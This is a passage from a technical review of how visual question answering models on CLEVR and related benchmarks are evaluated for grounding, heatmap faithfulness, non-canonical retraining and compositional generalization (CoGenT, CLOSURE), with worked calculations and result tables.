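The attention grid divides a 480 × 320 pixel CLEVR image into 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers about 34 × 23 pixels. Suppose an object's box is the size of one cell but is centered on the corner where four cells meet. If a map highlights all four cells, the detected box is four times the size of the object's box, and both overlap and IoU are 25%. If it highlights only one, overlap is still 25% and IoU drops to 14%. No selection of whole cells would pass, however well the model had located the object. Smoothing the map before applying the threshold can help, but the true boxes are also estimates, which adds further error.

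The threshold also causes problems when the weights in a map add up to 1, as MAC's do. If attention is split equally among four cells, each has a weight of 0.25, so none reaches 0.5 unless the map is first rescaled.

The scoring also penalizes a model that attends to one object at a time when a question involves two. For "Does the small ball have the same color as the small cylinder?", both objects have true boxes, but scoring uses only one attention map. A model that attended perfectly to the ball in one step and the cylinder in the next would have 100% precision, 50% recall and an F1 of 67%. On questions that compare attributes, Stack-NMN has an overlap precision of 84.57%, a recall of 47.64% and an F1 of 60.95%. These scores are close to those of perfect one-at-a-time attention, so the scoring rule probably accounts for most of the missing recall.

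Questions about absent objects have no true boxes, so any detected box lowers precision. Khan and colleagues found that Stack-NMN always focused on some object in the last step of answering these questions. On existence questions, its overlap recall was 74.15%, but its precision was only 26.91%.

The meaning of the overlap figures is somewhat uncertain. MAC with capsules and 12 steps has a recall of 94.61% on overlap and 49.84% on IoU. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to large attention maps, which they say the overlap measure doesn't penalise. But overlap is defined as intersection over detection, which does penalise boxes that are too large, as the 5 × 5 example shows, and is lenient only towards small ones. Either the explanation or the stated definition is wrong, so the IoU figures are safer to cite.

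Two extra calculations would make such scores easier to interpret. A researcher could reduce the true masks to the 14 × 14 grid and score them as if they were attention maps to find the highest score the grid allows. They could also score each real map against the boxes for a different question about the same image to get a baseline, which would include the gain from choosing the best of 12 steps.

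### Better maps without better answers

Khan and colleagues tried to improve the maps with capsules, which are small groups of neurons that each represent an object or part of one. A capsule has an activation, which indicates whether the object is present, and a 4 × 4 matrix that describes its properties. At each reasoning step, the model turns part of the question into a query *q* and uses it to weight the capsule types:

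masked capsules = softmax(η(*q*)) ⊙ *Y*.

Here *Y* holds the capsules at every position, η is a learned layer that scores each capsule type's relevance to the query, and ⊙ means multiplication type by type. If the query is "blue spheres", capsules that represent other things should receive little weight.

Capsules raised Stack-NMN's IoU F1 by 9 points and its accuracy by half a point. In the 12-step MAC, they raised IoU F1 by 24 points but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Part of the benefit comes from letting the question select features, which helps even without capsules. When Khan and colleagues applied the same kind of masking to ordinary convolutional features in Stack-NMN, IoU F1 rose from 42.11% to 45.49%. A capsule model of comparable size reached 50.42%. The capsule version also handled absent objects better, attending to the background on 677 of the 1,586 questions with no relevant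 object.

The most informative ablation replaced the soft weights with hard masking, which keeps only the highest-scoring capsule type at each step.

| Version of Stack-NMN | Answer accuracy | Overlap F1 | IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.18 | 59.12 | 42.11 |
| 16 capsule types, soft masking | 95.79 | 74.97 | 50.42 |
| 16 capsule types, hard masking | 88.48 | 67.67 | 45.69 |

With hard masking, the model's accuracy is 88.07% according to the text of the paper. That is almost 8 points lower than the original's, yet its grounding scores are higher. Khan and colleagues explain that under hard masking some capsule types are never selected during training, so they learn poor representations. A model can evidently attend to the right place and still fail to extract the information needed to answer. Spatial grounding is therefore weak evidence of concept grounding, and improving a model's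 maps doesn't necessarily improve its answers.

### Whether attention explains a decision

All these scores rest on the assumption that attention weights indicate what the model uses, which language researchers have debated since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights in text models were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much a small change to each input would affect the output. They also found very different attention distributions that led to equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to call any one distribution the reason for a prediction.

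Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation and that a fair test must consider the whole model. Even when they found reliable alternative attention distributions, these did poorly on a simple diagnostic. Two of their four proposed tests would be easy to adapt to CLEVR. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones to check whether the task needs attention at all. The other trains the model from several random starting points to measure how much the attention maps vary from this alone.

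*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) supports a position between these two. Removing the most attended item often affected the model more than removing another, but in many cases it had little effect. Attention was more informative when each item did not already contain information from its neighbours. This is a reason for caution with CLEVR, because MAC and Stack-NMN attend to the same kind of ResNet features as the parallel attention model. In those features, a cell beside an object can be enough to identify the object's colour.

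A high grounding score is still useful evidence that the model has located the relevant objects, since its maps would otherwise be unlikely to follow them from question to question. A low score is much more ambiguous, because the model may be using the wrong objects or its maps may be a poor record of what it uses. Telling these apart requires changing the attended or unattended regions and checking whether the answer changes.

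### Checking the heatmaps themselves

FiLM and many other networks don't produce attention maps as part of their reasoning. For these, researchers compute a heatmap afterwards, which gives each pixel a relevance value for a particular answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compares ten ways of doing this on a Relation Network, an end-to-end model that compares pairs of image cells in light of the question. The network was 93.3% accurate on the CLEVR test set.

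The benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 newly rendered images and exact pixel masks for every object. It contains 39,761 simple questions about a single object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and 100,000 ordinary CLEVR questions. Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it rewards a heatmap for covering the whole object, whereas a model may need only part of it. They use two other measures:

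mass accuracy = relevance inside the true mask / relevance in the whole image,

rank accuracy = share of the *K* most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where *K* is the number of pixels in the mask.

The table gives average results for five of the methods on simple questions that the model answered correctly.

| Heatmap method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
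|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP assigns 85% of the relevance to the target object and Grad-CAM assigns only 9%, although both methods were applied to the same answers from the same network. Someone who looked only at Grad-CAM's heatmaps might conclude that the network relied on the background.

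LRP starts with the model's score for its answer and passes it back through the layers, dividing it at each one. In the rule that worked best here, a neuron *i* receives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [(*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (*z*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ)⁺] *R*ⱼ,

leaving out a bias term. Each neuron *j* in the next layer shares its relevance *R*ⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead. It averages the gradient over each feature map, uses the averages to weight the maps, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Arras and colleagues suspect that the averaging dilutes the information about location.

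These scores show each method at its best, because Arras and colleagues chose its settings on the benchmark itself. The settings can change a score a great deal. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Its mass accuracy was 0.71 when the baseline was a uniform image in CLEVR's average colour, but 0.27 when it was a black image, which its developers had chosen. A user without true masks can't tune a method this way.

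The comparison is also partly circular. A heatmap counts as good if it highlights the target object, which is valid only if the model uses that object. Arras and colleagues defend this assumption with colour questions, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. LRP scored 0.87 on those, close to its result for all simple questions. However, a method tested only on a well-grounded model may not reveal bad grounding in another. Finding out would require testing it on a model known to rely on the wrong object.

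Earlier studies had ranked some of these methods the other way round. In one, Grad-CAM responded properly when researchers randomised a network's weights, but Guided Backpropagation did not. Another found that LRP and similar methods ignore a network's higher layers. Arras and colleagues reply that such tests alter the model or the data and so don't evaluate an explanation of the original prediction. Their results are a better answer to the claim about LRP, because in a Relation Network the question enters only after the convolutional layers. LRP's heatmaps usually picked out the object in the question, which they could not have done if they ignored everything above those layers.

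The score also depends on which objects count as relevant, so it is hard to interpret without that definition. For the question about the cube to the right of the metal sphere, CLEVR-Answers counts only the cube as relevant. The strictest mask for complex questions in CLEVR-XAI includes both the cube and the sphere, because the program has to identify each uniquely. The broadest question-specific mask includes every object returned by any program step after the first, which in the invented scene is every object except the red cube D. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the strictest mask and 0.91 with the broadest.

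### Reading out every step

Comparing only the objects behind the final answer does not check the earlier steps. *CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) checked them by replacing CLEVR's questions with referring expressions, phrases that pick out one or more objects. "How many cyan cubes are there?" becomes "The cyan cubes", and the correct output is a mask over those objects. Running each expression's program on the scene graph gives the true objects after every step, and rendering gives their exact visible outlines.

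Liu and colleagues also corrected a weakness in how CLEVR describes objects. The generator mentions each property with 50% probability, so a description usually includes several. They found that these properties alone make it quite easy to select the right object, without using its relation to another object. Their version varies how many objects fit each description.

Liu and colleagues' model, IEP-Ref, adapts IEP to this task. Each module passes the next a 20 × 20 grid with 128 values per cell, and a final Segment module converts the last grid into a mask. With correct programs, the masks had an average IoU of 0.816. After training, they attached the same Segment module to the output of every earlier module. This needed no further training because all modules produce grids of the same format.

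The intermediate masks matched the true objects well, with one exception. The Unique module receives a single object and should pass it on unchanged, but the average IoU dropped by 0.66 after it. The mask it produced often resembled a mask of everything except the object. The IoU recovered after the next module, which looks for objects in some relation to the first.

The recovery is evidence that Unique had preserved the information in a form that Segment could not decode. An observer who saw only the bad mask would have concluded that the information was lost. Only relation modules follow Unique in the templates, so Unique probably never ended a program, and training never required its output to work with Segment. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network uses Unique to prepare for the relation.

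Liu and colleagues also tested IEP-Ref on 10,000 expressions that matched no object, such as "the red sphere" in a scene without spheres. The correct mask is empty, but every training example had contained at least one object. The model produced a completely empty mask in just over a quarter of the cases and marked at most eight of the image's 102,400 pixels in just over a third. It marked more than eight in well over half the cases, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the model can handle false premises correctly holds only for some expressions. The figures don't show whether the model marked a stray patch of ten pixels or an entire wrong object in those cases.

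Liu and colleagues call their results the first direct, quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended, but those results apply to modules trained to produce masks. The original IEP learned from answers, and its last modules, such as Count, discard the positions needed to produce a mask, so the same method can't be used to check it.

A similar check on photographs had much worse results for modules trained on answers. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) used NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. Each module in their network outputs a probability for every candidate box. Experts marked the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples, and the researchers scored the modules against those boxes.

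| Network | Answer accuracy | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simpler counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simpler module, isolated words and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |
| Best possible with the candidate boxes | n/a | 0.89 |

All the networks received correct programs, so the errors came from the modules. The flexible counting module had access to the visual features, so it could identify the objects to count without using the output of earlier modules. In one example, the module that should have found the objects gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but the count was correct.

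One module could also do another's step. To check "All the dogs are black", one module should find the dogs and another should select the black ones. But the network processes the whole sentence before passing a word to a module, so its representation of "dogs" can already include information about "black". The first module may then find only the black dogs, leaving nothing for the second to do. Blanking out the other words prevented this leak of information, and extra training on labelled boxes from another dataset also helped. On CLEVR, Stack-NMN could have the same leak because its modules receive word representations computed from the whole question, whereas IEP's modules don't receive the question's words at all.

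When Subramanian and colleagues tested these visual networks on longer programs and new combinations of steps, the network with the least faithful modules tended to do best. In a text version of the network, however, supervising the modules raised F1 on held-out operations from 32.3 to 78.3. Correct intermediate outputs make errors easier to trace, but they don't guarantee that a model will generalise to unfamiliar questions.

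### Photographs and newer models

The mismatch between accuracy and grounding also appears across quite different models. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2020) tested five such models on GQA, a set of compositional questions about photographs. It compared the objects each model attended to in its last step with the annotated objects, and averaged the precision over a range of attention thresholds.

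| Model | Answer accuracy | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 60.30 | 21.31 |
| MMN | 59.33 | 52.26 |
| LCGN | 56.10 | 33.00 |
| Bottom-Up | 49.74 | 36.24 |
| NS-VQA, adapted to photographs | 28.81 | 29.57 |

LXMERT, a large transformer, has the highest accuracy of the five models but the lowest grounding score. The rank correlation between accuracy and grounding is −0.1, so accuracy does not predict grounding among these models. MMN, a module network, is nearly as accurate as LXMERT and has by far the best grounding score, but it was trained on the correct objects for each step. LXMERT's grounding score may be too low because Yang and colleagues reduced its 60 sets of attention weights, 12 in each of five layers, to one map by taking the maximum within each layer and averaging the layers. NS-VQA was nearly perfect on CLEVR but failed here mostly because its scene graphs of photographs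 were poor.

Many newer vision-language models write out their reasoning, so researchers can check their statements as well as maps. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning into visual claims and tests each one with object detectors and other tools. Its Step Grounding Rate is the share of claims in each step that the image or video supports, averaged over the steps. If a step mentions a red chair and a blue table but only the chair is there, it scores 0.5. The tools agreed with human judges 86% of the time, and about 14% of the steps could not be checked.

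The grounding rate correlated at 0.83 with how well models kept their performance on unfamiliar data, across eight models up to GPT-4o and three benchmarks of video and navigation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that grounding is a separate ability from accuracy. Their results make this doubtful, because on each benchmark the eight models rank in the same order by accuracy as by grounding rate. They report a correlation of 0.68 after controlling for accuracy, but the 24 data points come from only eight models, all old by the standards of 2026.

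Longer reasoning can weaken a model's grounding in the image. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the average grounding rate fell from 71.2% in the first quarter of a task to 52.8% in the last. In *ReGround*, Peng (2026) examined 2,510 samples from four benchmarks and found that attention to the image typically became more concentrated during a first round of reasoning, then spread out again when the model received the image a second time. Peng associates the concentration with a growing reliance on language patterns, so a sharply focused attention map does not necessarily indicate good grounding.

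Some models can also mark up or edit the image while they reason. *See2Think* (2026) scores three parts of this process separately from the answer: whether the model chose a relevant edit, whether the edited image matched the request, and whether the later reasoning used the edited image's contents. The third score helps address a weakness of attention maps, which is that a model can attend to the right evidence without using it.

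*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction that would be easy to apply to CLEVR. In a perceptual failure, the evidence a model extracts from the image lacks something the answer depends on. In a process failure, the evidence is there but the answer doesn't follow from it. For a CLEVR model with a readable scene graph, a researcher could run the question's true program on the model's own graph and compare the result with the model's answer. If the model answers "red" when asked about a green cube, the fault lies in its reasoning if the graph lists the cube as green, and in its perception if the graph lists it as red.

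## Retraining on questions with non-canonical answers

Bergen, Bahdanau and O'Donnell also tested whether their parallel attention model could learn a different idea of what an object is. They kept CLEVR's images and the wording of its questions, recalculated the answers under a new rule about what counts as an object, and trained the model on those answers. Questions answered under such a rule are called non-canonical. The rule isn't stated in the images or the questions, so the model can only learn it from the answers.

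Bergen and colleagues ran this test because what counts as an object depends on the conversation. People rearranging a room ignore the objects painted in a mural, while an art history lecturer may talk only about those objects. People also use the word "forest" to refer to many trees as one thing. If a model learns its grounding from language, it should be able to learn such conventions from the way people talk.

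### One scene under three rules

In the first task, red objects don't count toward the answers, and Bergen and colleagues removed every question containing the word "red". In the second, all the cubes in a scene count as one object, however far apart they are. This group has a property only if every cube has it. The cube task uses only questions without spatial relations, so there is no need to decide whether the group is left of a sphere that has cubes on both sides.

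The invented scene from the earlier sections has two small cubes, a green rubber one (C) and a red metal one (D). The other objects are a large gray metal sphere, a small blue rubber sphere and a large green metal cylinder.

| Question | Ordinary rule | Ignoring red | Grouping cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many small things are there? | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| How many green things are there? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
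| Is there a green cube? | yes | yes | no |
| Is there a small metal thing? | yes | no | no |
| What color is the cylinder? | green | green | green |
| What color is the small metal thing? | red | no answer | no answer |

The group of cubes is small because both cubes are small, but it has no colour or material because the cubes differ in both. Under the grouping rule, no cube is therefore green, and the cylinder is the only green thing.

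The last question has no answer under either new rule because the object it asks about no longer exists separately. Removing questions that contain "red" doesn't remove this one, because the word appears only in its answer. Bergen and colleagues must have either dropped such questions or given them a special answer, but they don't say which.

If the retraining data left out questions that no longer had an answer, the new rules can't change the answer to any remaining question about an object's size, colour, material or shape. CLEVR asks such a question only if the description fits exactly one object. If that object is still there, the answer is the same, and if it is gone, the question has no answer. Answers to existence questions can only change from "yes" to "no", and counts can only go down. In the red task, comparisons of two numbers can change in either direction.

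### Accuracy on the questions that changed

Bergen and colleagues report accuracy on all validation questions and separately on target questions, whose answers differ from those in the original CLEVR.

| Task | All questions | Target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring red objects | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| Grouping cubes | 98.8% | 90.1% |

The scores in the first column could be high even if the model had learned very little of the new rule. A scene without red objects has the same answers under the red rule as under the ordinary rule, and so does a scene with fewer than two cubes under the cube rule. A model that followed the ordinary rule perfectly would get every target question wrong and all the others right.

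The two columns are enough to calculate how well such a model would do at worst. Let *t* be the share of questions that are targets, *e*_T the error rate on targets and *e*_U the error rate on unchanged questions. The overall error rate is

*E* = *t* · *e*_T + (1 − *t*) · *e*_U.

The second term can't be negative, so *t* is at most *E*/*e*_T. This limit is 2.2/9.1, or about 24%, for the red task and 1.2/9.9, or about 12%, for the cube task. A model that answered ordinary CLEVR questions perfectly but had learned nothing about the new rules would therefore score at least 76% on the red task and 88% on the cube task.

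The true shares are probably smaller, because these limits assume that the model made no mistakes on unchanged questions. If its error rate on those questions in the red task was 1.1%, the same as on ordinary CLEVR, then targets made up about 14% of the set. That rate would be a poor estimate for the cube task, whose questions are simpler than ordinary ones. Running the programs under both rules and counting the answers that differ would give the exact shares, provided unanswerable questions are treated in the same way.

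The model's accuracy of about 90% on targets is good evidence that it learned both rules, since applying the ordinary rule to them would give 0%. Always answering "no" would be right for every existence question among the targets, but it would be wrong for the many unchanged questions whose answer is still "yes", which would make overall accuracy lower than it is.

It is harder to tell why the model does worse on targets than on the other questions. It may sometimes have failed to apply the new rule, but targets also include a large share of counting questions, which were IEP's weakest type on ordinary CLEVR too. To separate these explanations, it would help to know the ordinary model's accuracy on the same questions with their ordinary answers, and how often the retrained model's wrong answers match those ordinary answers. Frequent matches would suggest that the retrained model was still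 counting red objects or counting cubes separately.

### What a pass proves

A model that passes the retraining test can adjust how it uses a scene to fit the answers it learns from. Bergen and colleagues contrast this with NS-CL, whose pretrained detector determines the set of objects, so learning from answers can't remove a box or merge two boxes.

NS-CL could still pass the tests. Mao and colleagues train the network that extracts features from each box, so it could learn to give red objects features that match no word. The model would then answer "How many cubes are there?" correctly even though the red cube still had a box. Grouping cubes would be more awkward, but possible in principle because the features of each box also include information about the whole image. In a scene with two small cubes, the model could count each as half a small thing. Bergen and colleagues didn't train NS-CL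 or any other model on the two tasks, so it isn't known whether a fixed detector is a handicap in practice.

The parallel attention model can also ignore a red cube in several ways. It can avoid attending to the cube, attend to it but give that slot an objecthood value near zero, or attend to it but treat the slot as an object whose properties match none of the words in the questions. All three can produce the same answers, but only the first changes where the model attends.

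The evidence that attention changed is a set of pictures. In the red task, they show several scenes in which the summed attention of all the slots leaves out the red objects. In the cube task, they show that the one slot the model classifies as a cube has its attention spread over the cubes. The pictures support the first explanation for the scenes shown, but Bergen and colleagues don't report how often it holds.

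For the cube task, they discuss a scene in which all the cubes are gray, so the group is gray too. Scenes with cubes of different colours would be a harder test, because when every cube is gray, a model could imitate grouping by keeping one cube and ignoring the rest, and still count the gray things correctly. In the invented scene, a model that kept only the green cube C would correctly count two small things but would count two green things instead of one. A separate score for questions about properties that the cubes don't share would reveal this error.

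Passing either test also doesn't show that the model's original grounding was correct, because retraining on different answers changes the model's weights. An end-to-end network such as FiLM might learn the new answers just as well, since nothing in its design limits it to CLEVR's usual objects. The evidence for the original grounding is the scene-graph score, and Bergen and colleagues don't report one for the retrained versions.

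### A stronger version of the test

A stronger test would train several models on the same changed answers, including one with a fixed detector and one without object slots. It would also need a new question-only baseline, because the new rules turn some "yes" answers into "no" and lower many counts. These changes undo part of CLEVR's balancing and make answers easier to guess from the wording. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

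Wang, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Mediated, Object-Centric Representation Learning*, show how to measure a change in what a model treats as one object. They started with Slot Attention, a network that learns to divide an image into objects by reconstructing it, and trained it further on questions and answers about pictures of household goods. They compared the regions it found with and without this language training against the objects' true outlines, averaging the results over three runs. With the language training, the share of objects split between several regions fell from 15.7% to 10.0%.

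Wang and colleagues also tested images of chairs in which each leg, arm, seat and back counted as a separate object. Training on descriptive sentences reduced the share of regions that covered more than one part from 23.0% to 2.9%, averaged over four runs. They count a region as covering an object if it includes at least 20% of the object's pixels.

The same measurement would work for Bergen and colleagues' tasks if success were defined differently. For the cube task, a researcher could count how often exactly one active slot covers all the cubes and nothing else. For the red task, they could measure how much attention falls on red objects before and after retraining, and check the objecthood values of any slots that still attend to red objects. Both would require newly rendered scenes with object outlines. Repeating the red task with each of the other seven colours would show whether the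 result is specific to red.

The more recent *CTRL-O* (2025) also measures how language influences slots. It uses a phrase to choose which object a slot should represent, then checks the slot's region against object outlines in photographs. This is an easier way to direct a slot than Bergen and colleagues' method, because the phrase names the object and the model doesn't have to infer a rule from changed answers.

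### Later tests that state the new rule

No later paper appears to have reused the two tasks. The closest tests also leave the image unchanged but describe the change in words. They measure whether a model can apply a stated change. A model could do this well but fail to learn an unstated rule from answers, or the reverse.

*CLEVR_HYP* (Sampat, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) pairs CLEVR-style images with an action, such as removing, adding, moving or repainting an object, and a question about the resulting scene. The paper's best system on the main test set edits a scene graph to reflect the action, then answers the question using NS-VQA's method. It scored 70.5%, while people scored 98.4% on a sample of 500 questions. NS-VQA is nearly perfect on ordinary CLEVR, so working out the changed scene was evidently much harder than answering questions about a visible one.

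Sampat and colleagues keep only questions whose answer the action changes, so a model that ignores the action and gives the ordinary answer scores zero. This fixes the problem with overall accuracy, but a model could still get every yes/no question right by ignoring the action and giving the opposite of the ordinary answer. A test therefore needs both questions whose answers change and questions whose answers don't, with a separate score for each.

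In *What If the TV Was Off?*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty with photographs. They used ChatGPT to add hypothetical premises to existing questions, but many random premises left yes/no answers unchanged or impossible to determine. They therefore had ChatGPT reverse the answer first and then invent a premise to fit. The accuracy of VisProg, a system that answers questions by writing programs, fell from 75.4% on the original yes/no questions to 29.5% on the new ones. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that VisProg often kept giving the original answer.

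A model may also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, such as addition in base 9. To check that the models understood each new condition, they added a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9. The models usually did better than chance under the new conditions but consistently worse than under the usual ones. To adapt this check to the red task, a researcher could tell a vision-language model to ignore red objects, show it a single red cube and ask whether the scene contains any objects. If it answers yes, its errors on harder questions may have little to do with counting or spatial reasoning.

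Models from 2026 can still apply a familiar rule when the task gives a different one. In one example from *MMCL-Bench* (2026), the task states a modified rule for a game like shogi (Japanese chess) that lets a player have two unpromoted pawns in the same column but not three. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the standard rule, which forbids two, and rejected a legal move. This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

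Models score poorly on the largest recent test of hypothetical scenes, but it is hard to tell whether the hypothetical part is the reason. *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, three photographs of a room and asked what would follow if an object moved or turned. In four of the benchmark's six tasks, nothing in the room changes. Average accuracy was between 8 and 31% on each of the six, compared with 81 to 97% for the majority answer of three people. The models stayed close to chance on one of the unchanged-room tasks, which asks for directions and distances from an imagined position. A model that can't work out the original layout will also fail when an object moves, so measuring the effect of the change requires asking about the same objects before and after it.

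## Testing new combinations of colours, shapes and phrases

A model that has learned "red" and "cube" as separate concepts should recognise a red cube even if none appeared in its training data. Likewise, a model that can interpret "the same size as the ball" in one kind of question should be able to interpret it in another. Ordinary CLEVR accuracy tests neither ability, because the training and test sets contain the same combinations of properties and the same question families. The Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT) withholds some combinations of colour and shape from training, and a later benchmark, CLOSURE, does the same with combinations of phrases. Most models do much worse on both, but low scores on CLOSURE often have causes unrelated to vision.

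### Swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders

Johnson and colleagues introduced CoGenT together with CLEVR. It has two versions of the dataset, which differ only in the colours of two shapes.

| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan | all eight colours |
| Condition B | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow | all eight colours |

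Models train on condition A and then answer questions about images from both conditions. The 2016 attention model named the colour of cubes and cylinders with 85% accuracy in condition A and 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres was about the same in both, so the images in condition B are not harder in general. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%.

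A model can name the wrong colour because it misjudged the colour or because it looked at the wrong object. The material questions give a rough idea of how much each contributed. A model that looks at the wrong object still names the right material about half the time, so the 9-point fall in accuracy on material questions suggests that it picked the wrong object in about an additional 18% of questions. That would lower accuracy on colour questions by about 16 points. The actual fall was 34 points, so misjudged colours probably account for roughly half of it.

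The models that later came close to the maximum accuracy on CLEVR have the same weakness. Two other designs do somewhat better. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) describes a model that follows the grammatical structure of the question. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) trained a standard Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The last two columns give accuracy after fine-tuning (further training) on 30,000 questions about 3,000 images from condition B.

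| Model | A | B | A, after fine-tuning | B, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no image | 55.2 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 54.9 |
| Image model without attention | 63.7 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Attention model, 2017 version | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| IEP | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Transformer | 97.5 | 78.9 | – | – |
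| Dependency-tree model | 97.4 | 83.5 | – | – |

All five models with more than 96% accuracy in condition A lose 14 to 23 points in condition B. Part of the loss may come from the wording, since even the LSTM that receives no image loses 4 points. In condition A, cubes have only four colours, so a model can learn to guess a cube's colour from those four, and every such guess is wrong in condition B.

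The size of the drop means little without the starting score. The image model without attention loses only 7 points, but it started from a much lower score. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with referring expressions and found that models that output a box around the object did almost equally well in both conditions, while models that output a mask showed a larger gap. They say the box models learned to combine properties, which is convincing only to the extent that those models were accurate to begin with.

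### Why shape suffers more than colour

Mascharka and colleagues traced TbD's failure to one concept by measuring how often the model correctly identified an object's shape and colour, separately for the combinations in each condition.

| | Combinations from A | Combinations from B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, trained on A | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Colour, trained on A | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Shape, after fine-tuning on B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
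| Colour, after fine-tuning on B | 0.90 | 0.86 |

TbD can identify colours in new combinations of colour and shape, but not shapes. In one scene, its attention for cubes missed a cyan cube and fell partly on a brown cylinder. Its attention for brown objects covered all of them, including the cylinder.

The training images probably explain the asymmetry. In condition A, the colour of any object that isn't a sphere determines whether it is a cube or a cylinder, so a model can tell the two apart without examining their outlines. Shape doesn't determine colour, because a cube can be any of four colours. The training images therefore leave the meanings of "cube" and "cylinder" much less certain than that of "brown". A model that relied entirely on colour to distinguish the two shapes would mistake both cubes in the invented scene, which are green and red, for cylinders.

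FiLM's failure lies partly in how it uses the question. Perez and colleagues found that it had learned that cubes are not cyan. To get round this, they calculated the settings γ and β for a question about cyan cubes from three questions with familiar combinations:

cyan cubes = cyan spheres + brown cubes − brown spheres.

With these settings, the model could count cyan cubes correctly. The method applied to a third of the questions in condition B and raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7% without further training. The image network must therefore have kept colour and shape at least partly separate, but the question's usual settings did not use this separation.

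Fine-tuning restores accuracy in condition B, but the combinations are then no longer new. Its effect on condition A is more informative. IEP drops to 76.1% there and FiLM to 80.8%, not far above their condition B scores before fine-tuning, so they may have replaced one set of associations with the other. Johnson and colleagues expect that training on both conditions together would reduce this loss. TbD still scores 96.9% in condition A, which hides most of the decline in its recognition of shapes in the old colours, from 0.90 to 0.77.

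These results do not show that a model trained on the whole of CLEVR confuses colour with shape. CoGenT requires retraining on images that restrict which colours some shapes can have, whereas ordinary CLEVR has cubes in every colour. The best version of TbD, trained on ordinary CLEVR, attended to the right objects with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.99. CoGenT tests what a model learns when its training data do not force it to separate colour from shape, which matters if the model will later be used on combinations missing from that data.

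### Scene parsers and newer results

Models that first turn the image into a list of objects can have this problem built in. If NS-VQA's detector were trained only on condition A, 16 of its 48 object classes would have no training examples.

In *Multimodal Graph Networks for Compositional Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Saqur and Narasimhan swapped the same colours in single-object scenes and asked models whether a caption was true. Two baseline models fell from about 99% to 77.5% and 79.7%, while their own model, MGN, fell only from 99.6% to 98.2%. But MGN receives the names of the object's properties from a pretrained scene parser, so the result shows that MGN matches captions to those names well. Whether the whole system can recognise new combinations depends on what the parser was trained on.

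Researchers still use CoGenT. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, report a 1.5% improvement over the best earlier method, using only answers as training labels. Their method alters all of a model's concept features except one and trains the model to leave that one unchanged. During training, it also changes some features to create new combinations and requires the answer to change accordingly.

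The web images used to train many vision-language models almost certainly include red cubes and brown cylinders, so condition B does not test those models on new combinations.

### Familiar phrases in unfamiliar places

In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) kept CLEVR's images but changed the questions. Their benchmark needs no retraining, so it tests the same trained model that was scored on CLEVR.

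CLEVR questions identify objects by position ("left of the ball") or by a shared property ("the same size as the ball"), but they use shared-property phrases in fewer places. For example, they never join a shared-property phrase to another phrase with "and" or "or". Bahdanau and colleagues found seven kinds of question in which they could replace a spatial phrase with a shared-property phrase, and wrote 3,600 test questions of each kind. As a control, they tested every model on the most similar questions in CLEVR.

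| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial inside "same" | Is there a cube that is the same size as the thing left of the ball? |
| "Same" inside spatial | Is there a cube behind the ball that is the same color as the cylinder? |
| Comparison | There is another cube that is the same size as the ball; is it the same color as the cylinder? |
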